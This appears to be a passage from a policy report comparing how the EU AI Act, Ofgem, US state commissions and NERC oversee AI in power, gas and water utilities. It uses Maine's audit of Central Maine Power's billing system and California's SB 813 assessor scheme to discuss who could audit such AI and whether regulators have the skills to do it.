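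The act requires a way to stop the AI safely, but not the ability to run the grid afterwards. Providers must make their systems robust, and backup plans are mentioned only as one way to do this. Utilities must assign competent people to oversee the AI, but the act sets no minimum number and doesn't require drills. Separate EU rules on electricity emergencies require transmission operators to have a backup control room that can take over within three hours. As with NERC's similar standard, the backup room could run the same faulty AI as the main one.

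### Who checks the provider's work?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system for utilities normally assesses the system itself. It signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and registers it with a national authority. The act also provides for outside assessors, called "notified bodies", but among the uses the act lists as high-risk, they currently assess only biometric systems such as face recognition. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law.

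National authorities can demand the documentation and investigate a system already in use. A company that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. It can be fined even if no accident occurs, which makes the fine a better incentive than an outage penalty. If a company that neglected its monitoring had a one in ten chance each year of being inspected and fined €5 million, its expected loss would be €500,000 a year. It is unknown whether authorities will inspect that often.

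The provider's technical documentation contains much of what would go into a safety case, including the system's purpose, test results and known risks. But it describes a product the vendor may sell to utilities in 20 countries, while a safety case for the voltage controller would cover 100 named feeders and the staff who look after them. The act does not require the utility to write anything like that.

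### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the European Union regulation, the date moved because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Applying the duties on time would have raised costs, because companies would have had to guess what compliance meant.

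This is a reasonable argument for delaying the provider's duties, which depend heavily on the standards. It is weaker for the utility's duties, which the delay also covers, because a utility doesn't need a European standard to keep logs for six months or to put a trained person in charge of an AI system.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, so 16 extra months of sales could leave a lot of AI exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may apply to some city-owned utilities. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining a model counts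 as a significant design change.

### From advice to control

An earlier section described a program that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. Suppose network companies in Britain and the EU buy it as an adviser in 2027 and let it operate switches without human approval in 2028.

| Event | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The company buys the adviser | Ofgem recommends a risk assessment and testing, but the company files nothing | The high-risk duties have not started, and the draft guidelines would probably exclude the program anyway |
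| Operators use its advice | Ofgem recommends training and monitoring, and can inspect computer security | The company must support its staff's knowledge of AI |
| The AI starts to operate switches | Ofgem recommends guardrails and operators who can step in | The AI almost certainly becomes high-risk, so the provider must finish its documentation and assessment first |
| The vendor retrains the model | Ofgem recommends change control | The provider must assess it again if the change is substantial and unplanned |
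| The AI causes a blackout | Ofgem can fine the company if it broke a licence condition | The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption, and the national authority can investigate |

The EU therefore requires evidence when the AI starts to act. Britain has no equivalent requirement, so a company could switch its AI from advising to controlling without telling Ofgem. Neither regime requires an outside audit before the change.

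The European approach still depends on the difference between advice and control, so it has the same weakness as PRC-012-2. A company could have an operator press a button and argue that its AI was only advisory, and therefore not a safety component. The act doesn't require a company to record how it reached that conclusion, whereas a provider that relies on one of the act's exceptions, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, has to document its reasons and register the system.

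Responsibility may also move to the network company when the AI takes control. If the vendor sold the program only to give advice and the company connects it to the switches, the company has changed the program's purpose and becomes the provider. It must then produce technical documentation for a model that somebody else trained. Under the European Union amendments, the original vendor must help by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to become a high-risk system. Many vendors will probably include this statement in their contracts, so a utility that may want closed-loop control later should negotiate for the information and testing access before it buys.

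### Comparison with the United States

The table compares a general AI law, a sector regulator's guidance and the two American systems.

| | EU AI Act | Ofgem's guidance | US state commissions | NERC standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for high-risk AI from December 2027 | No, but licence conditions are | Yes, once a commission issues an order | Yes, if the AI does a job that a standard covers |
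| Evidence before use | The provider's own tests and documents | Recommended | Possible as a condition of payment or service | Outside approval for remedial action schemes |
| Fallback capacity | A way to stop the AI | Recovery arrangements recommended | Possible, but no known order for AI | Backup control centres and certified operators |
| Outside checks | Investigations by national authorities | Inspections of computer security | Questions and reviews in rate cases | Regular audits against the standards |
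| Largest gap | AI that only advises | No point at which a company must show its evidence | AI that adds no visible cost | Local networks, gas and water |

The strictest check before use is in an American standard, PRC-012-2, which was not written with AI in mind. It allows a reliability coordinator to stop an automatic scheme from entering service, while the EU lets the provider approve its own system. But PRC-012-2 covers only one kind of equipment on the high-voltage grid. The EU's AI Act also covers local electricity lines, gas and water, and it regulates the vendor directly.

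Ofgem sets the spending allowances of network companies, and it already gives them some money that they must return if they don't use it as agreed. It could use these powers to fund fallback staff on the same terms and require a yearly drill as proof, much as an American commission could with a one-way account.

South Korea also has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It treats AI in energy supply and drinking water production as "high-impact" if the AI could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Companies must then have a risk management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. As in the EU, nobody outside the company has to approve the system first.

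The European law could help American commissions even though it doesn't apply to them. A vendor that sells the same high-risk controller in both markets will have to write technical documentation for Europe, including test results and known limitations. In a rate case, commission staff or an intervenor could ask the utility for a copy. The vendor might insist on confidentiality, which commissions can usually arrange, but it could no longer claim that producing the documents would be too expensive.

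## Who could audit the AI, and are regulators able to judge it?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system for utilities normally assesses its own compliance. Many American commissions have a stronger power, because they can send an outside auditor into a utility. What they would learn about an AI system depends on what they ask the auditor to examine.

### Spending, procedure and behaviour

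For the hypothetical electric company's voltage controller, an auditor of spending would check that the company spent the $30 million on the controller and that the price was reasonable. An auditor of procedure would check that the company followed its own rules, such as having an engineer approve each new model. An auditor of behaviour would feed the controller recorded sensor readings and check whether its choices would keep every home between 114 and 126 volts.

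A utility could pay a fair price for its AI, document every update and still leave the last house on a feeder with 113 volts. Only an audit of the AI's behaviour would catch this. Commissions examine spending in every rate case, and NERC's auditors check compliance with its standards, but neither routinely tests what a model does.

*Independent Evaluations*, published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists questions for AI auditors, including whether a system suits the setting where people actually use it, whether it performs as claimed, and whether its risks are low enough. An auditor can't answer these questions from invoices and sign-off sheets.

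Many commissions can also order a management audit, a broad examination of how a utility runs its business. Under the Maine Legislature's *§113. Management audit*, the state's commission may examine whether a utility's operations are effective, prudent and efficient by industry standards, or anything else relevant to rates. It may choose the auditor and require the utility to sign the contract and pay. Customers then repay the utility, unless the audit contributes to a finding of imprudence and a disallowance, in which case the commission decides how to split the cost. The law doesn't mention AI, but an AI controller that runs the local grid is part of a utility's operations.

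### The audit of Central Maine Power

Central Maine Power (CMP) has about 640,000 customers. It switched to a new billing system called SmartCare at the end of October 2017, just as a windstorm cut power to nearly half a million people in the state. A very cold winter followed, and many customers complained that their bills had at least doubled. The commission had to determine whether complicated software was making mistakes. SmartCare was not AI, but an AI system could easily raise the same question.

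The commission hired Liberty Consulting Group, a Pennsylvania firm, to find out. The firm's *Forensic Audit of CMP's Metering and Billing Systems* (2018) followed six months of meter readings from more than 650,000 accounts through the utility's computers. At each of two transfers, 99.8% of the readings matched. The auditors also recalculated most of 3.9 million bills and found no errors large enough to explain the complaints. They concluded that cold weather and higher supply prices had caused most of the high bills.

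But billing errors had affected more than 100,000 accounts. Liberty blamed CMP for testing SmartCare too little, understaffing the project and launching the system before it was ready.

The auditors also described a fault in about 350,000 meters made by GE. A meter interrupted while resetting after a power cut could count the electricity on one 120-volt circuit twice and ignore the other. The two errors mostly cancelled out, although perhaps several thousand customers paid too much or too little. GE had offered a fix in October 2012, in notes that nobody at CMP remembered receiving. CMP noticed symptoms in 2014, decided to wait until it could update all the meters remotely, and didn't learn the exact cause until 2018.

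A separate auditor for Maine's public advocate, who represents customers, blamed flaws in SmartCare for some of the high bills. According to Bangor Daily News' *Regulators' staff finds no systemic problem with CMP's billing system* (2020), the commission's staff found no systemic fault but wanted independent tests of the remaining problems. The deputy advocate, Andrew Landry, replied that both auditors had done too little to identify the cause.

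The commissioners ruled at the end of January 2020 that CMP had introduced SmartCare imprudently. They ordered it to retest the software under outside supervision, report monthly on the remaining defects and write a maintenance plan, all at its own expense, as News Center Maine reported. They also cut its return on equity by one percentage point, to 8.25%. Maine Public's *Regulators Impose $10M Penalty, New Standards On CMP For Poor Customer Service* put the loss to shareholders at almost $10 million over 18 months. Shareholders also had to pay for the $580,000 audit, as Valigra reported in *Maine regulators order CMP shareholders to pay for $580K audit* (2020). The audit would otherwise have cost customers about 91 cents each.

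A second audit, Liberty Consulting Group's *Central Maine Power's Management Structure and Affiliate Services* (2021), attributes the company's poor performance to cuts in staff and other resources that its parent company, Avangrid, made to meet investors' expectations. The cuts made it harder to deal with SmartCare's problems, an example of the temptation to save on the people a utility needs when its software fails. Managers had also paid most attention to measures that affected earnings or penalties, while inspection and tree trimming declined.

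In February 2022 the commission lifted the penalty because service had improved (Valigra 2022, *Maine regulators lift historic poor performance penalty on CMP*). It kept the quarterly reports in place and opened an investigation into the company's management. Maine's rules now also provide for an independent audit of each large private electric utility's metering and billing systems every five years. The commission picks the auditor and must ensure the methods are rigorous (Code of Maine Rules, *Independent Audits of Metering and Billing Systems*).

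The audit had consequences, but they came 27 months after SmartCare's launch, long enough for a vendor to replace an AI model several times.

### What an auditor would need

Liberty depended heavily on CMP for its evidence. Liberty's auditors watched CMP test 60 meters, which took more than an hour each, and all 60 passed. If those meters were a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of CMP's meters were inaccurate, but that could still be as many as 31,000 meters. The stronger evidence came from CMP's own records, including tests of more than 2,000 meters that customers had complained about, none of which had failed.

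An auditor of AI would also have to use the company's records for most of the work. The table lists the main ones.

| What the auditor needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Finding out which models exist and what each one controls or advises on |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and operators' responses | Reconstructing a decision, and seeing whether operators ever reject the advice |
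| Version history | Knowing which model was running at the time |
| Test results, including failures | Comparing what the company knew with what it decided |
| Incident records, including near misses | Finding faults that a limiter or an operator caught in time |
| Access to the vendor | Running the model on cases the auditor chooses, and asking about known faults |

Several of these were missing in Maine. The meters stored their readings for only 2 to 12 days, so Liberty couldn't check the winter readings and had to rely on statistics about the communications network. CMP had not kept full records of the faulty GE meters either, and by 2018 there was no practical way to identify the customers it had billed wrongly. The lost notice from GE is also a reason for auditors to question the vendor directly.

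Logs take up so little storage that space is a poor reason to keep them short. The voltage controller makes 28,800 choices a day. If each one used 1,000 sensor readings of eight bytes, a year of inputs would take up about 84 gigabytes, and five years would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model may be harder. If the model ran on the vendor's computers and the vendor has retired it, the auditor can read the old decisions but can't test how the model would have responded to other inputs. The utility's contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve old versions.

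The auditor should also check the inventory, because a company may not know everything it runs. Software invoices and network records could reveal a subscription or a new feature that nobody listed.

### Confidential records

Complete logs could help an attacker by showing where the sensors are and which lines are close to their limits. Vendors also want to keep their models and test results from competitors. Rate cases usually handle confidential material with a protective order, under which the utility files a full version for the commission and for parties who sign a confidentiality agreement, and a redacted version for everyone else.

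Maine's law on management audits also lets the public advocate request and comment on what the utility gives the auditor. For the high-voltage grid, FERC can designate records as critical infrastructure information, which a 2015 federal law exempts from public records requests. People with a good reason to see these records can still apply for access.

These arrangements let the parties to a case examine the evidence, but they keep it from others who could use it. Suppose 30 utilities run the same model, and an auditor in one state finds that it misreads a failed sensor. If the finding stays in a sealed file, the other 29 may not hear about it unless the vendor tells them. A commission could avoid this by publishing the model's name and version, the type of fault and the correction, without saying where the equipment is.

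### California's independent assessors

Few firms can audit both a power grid and an AI model. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, may help create more AI auditors. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A second law from the same day, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns the registration of AI auditors.

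The scheme is voluntary, according to the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, so a utility doesn't have to hire an assessor before it uses AI. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a stricter Illinois law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits. Those audits could cover a company whose model a utility uses, but they wouldn't test how the model behaves in the utility's control room.

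Under SB 813, assessors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether assessors are free from the company's control. But the company would still choose its assessor, so it could hire two and show the commission only the better report. An assessor who hoped for more work would also have a reason to be lenient. A commission could prevent this by choosing the assessor itself, as Maine's does, and requiring the utility to file every report.

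The law also sets no standard for how safe the AI must be. Amendments on 24 August removed instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards, which BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed. Applicants will propose their own measures and methods instead. One assessor might accept the voltage controller if it fails less than once in 340 choices, while another might insist on less than once in 10,000.

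A commission could use an assessor's report as evidence, but probably not as its only evidence. In *The Utility Reform Network v. Public Utilities Commission* (2014), a California court annulled the CPUC's approval of a PG&E power plant because the finding that the plant was needed rested on uncorroborated hearsay from the grid operator. An assessor would therefore have to testify and answer the other parties' questions. The commissioners would also have to decide for themselves whether the service was safe, because the legislature gave them that job.

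If the assessor was wrong, the utility would still have to answer for its service. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts in injury or property damage lawsuits to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

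Customers would find it harder to sue the assessor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's supreme court held that financial auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their clients, although people a report is specifically meant to influence can sue over negligent misstatements. That case was about investors' losses, and a court might rule differently on a house fire. The state could also withdraw the assessor's designation, but this wouldn't compensate anyone.

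A favourable report could move the cost of a failure onto customers, because the utility would argue in a prudence review that it was reasonable to trust a state-designated assessor. A commission could keep some of the risk with the assessor by requiring it to carry insurance and accept liability to customers in its contract, though the assessor would raise its fees to match.

### Staff, money and skills

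Public Utilities Fortnightly's *8,126 Staff* reports that 51 commissions, including the one in Washington, DC, have 8,126 employees in total. That is an average of about 159 each, and many of those employees work on other services, such as telephone or transport. Oregon's governor proposed 146 positions and $129.9 million for the state commission's two-year budget, according to the Oregon Legislature's *2025-27 Budget Review*. The proposal included five extra positions, mainly for a growing workload in areas such as wildfire prevention and clean energy.

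Some commissions can't fill the jobs they already have. In August 2025, Oklahoma's rate case division was at least four people short and expected more cases, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission* (2025). State budget analysts have also asked the Maryland Public Service Commission to explain its long-term vacancies.

No one seems to have counted the commission staff who can test an AI model. The commissioners may have no technical background either. The Platte Institute's *Who are the commissioners and how are they chosen?* notes that some states ask for experience in fields such as engineering, finance or law, but most of these requirements are open to interpretation. The profession most often given a reserved seat is law.

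Commissions also depend on utilities for much of what they know. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that commissions have little money for independent analysis to challenge a utility's proposals. It adds that consumer advocates have fewer resources and less information than the utilities they oppose. New York's commission had to order its utilities to list their AI before it could know what there was to audit.

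NARUC, the commissioners' association, hosts training material on AI, but at least some of it doesn't cover how to examine a utility's AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Regulators*, a set of slides by a Florida commissioner giving personal views, instead introduces chatbots and tools that generate images, audio and video. One example asks ChatGPT to rank state commissions' ethics rules. The slides advise regulators to insist on citations and tell them they can use AI effectively without being proficient in it. That may be true for summarising a filing, but regulators would need proficiency to judge a controller.

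AI could still make the work cheaper. A coding agent could write a program that replays a year of the voltage controller's choices and lists every one that would have left a home's voltage outside the permitted range. But someone at the commission would have to know which range to use, check that the program was correct, and notice if the company had left stormy days out of the data.

States could also share specialists. If ten commissions split the cost of four people at $250,000 a year each, every commission would pay $100,000 a year, far less than the $1.4 million a year that the CPUC first expected to spend on SB 1011. Maryland's commission already works with its neighbours on the regional grid through the Organization of PJM States.

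### Are commissions unfit for this work?

Critics could reasonably say that elections are part of the problem, along with the shortage of experts. Voters elect commissioners in about ten states, and in November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two commissioners after a campaign dominated by power bills. A commissioner who fears the same result might not want to approve $800,000 a year for fallback staff who are rarely needed, because customers would see the cost on their bills immediately but might never see the benefit. The same fear could make commissioners tougher on an expensive AI purchase, but that would not necessarily make the AI safer.

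Utilities can also influence the people who regulate them. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the utility FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a consultant who was about to become chairman of Ohio's utility commission, in return for official help. The chairman, Samuel Randazzo, denied wrongdoing and died before trial. Bribery on this scale is rare, but even an honest commission can trust a company's engineers too much, especially if none of its own staff understand the model.

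Defenders of the commissions can argue that commissioners can rule on a nuclear plant without knowing how to design one. They hire consultants, let opposing parties hire others, and have lawyers question both under oath. In Maine, two auditors disagreed, 80 customers gave sworn testimony, and the commission punished CMP for poor management even though it accepted that most of the bills were right. It has since based a formal investigation of another utility on an outside audit, according to Mainebiz's *Maine Public Utilities Commission to investigate Versant Power*. The study of cloud software weakly suggests that commissions may also improve with practice.

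This is a good answer for audits of spending and procedure. Commissioners don't need to understand a neural network to see that a company skipped its tests or lost a warning from its vendor. The AI's behaviour is harder to judge because there is often no single right answer to which line it should have switched during a storm, whereas Liberty could recalculate a bill from the approved prices. Two experts could disagree in good faith, and commissioners who had not set a pass mark in advance would have little basis for choosing between them.

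A hearing also needs an opponent with enough money and access to challenge the utility's expert. Maine's public advocate had both, but there may be no such opponent in a small water company's rate case. Parties also often settle before the hearing, so a commission that wanted to hear the experts questioned about an AI system would have to exclude the system's safety from the settlement.
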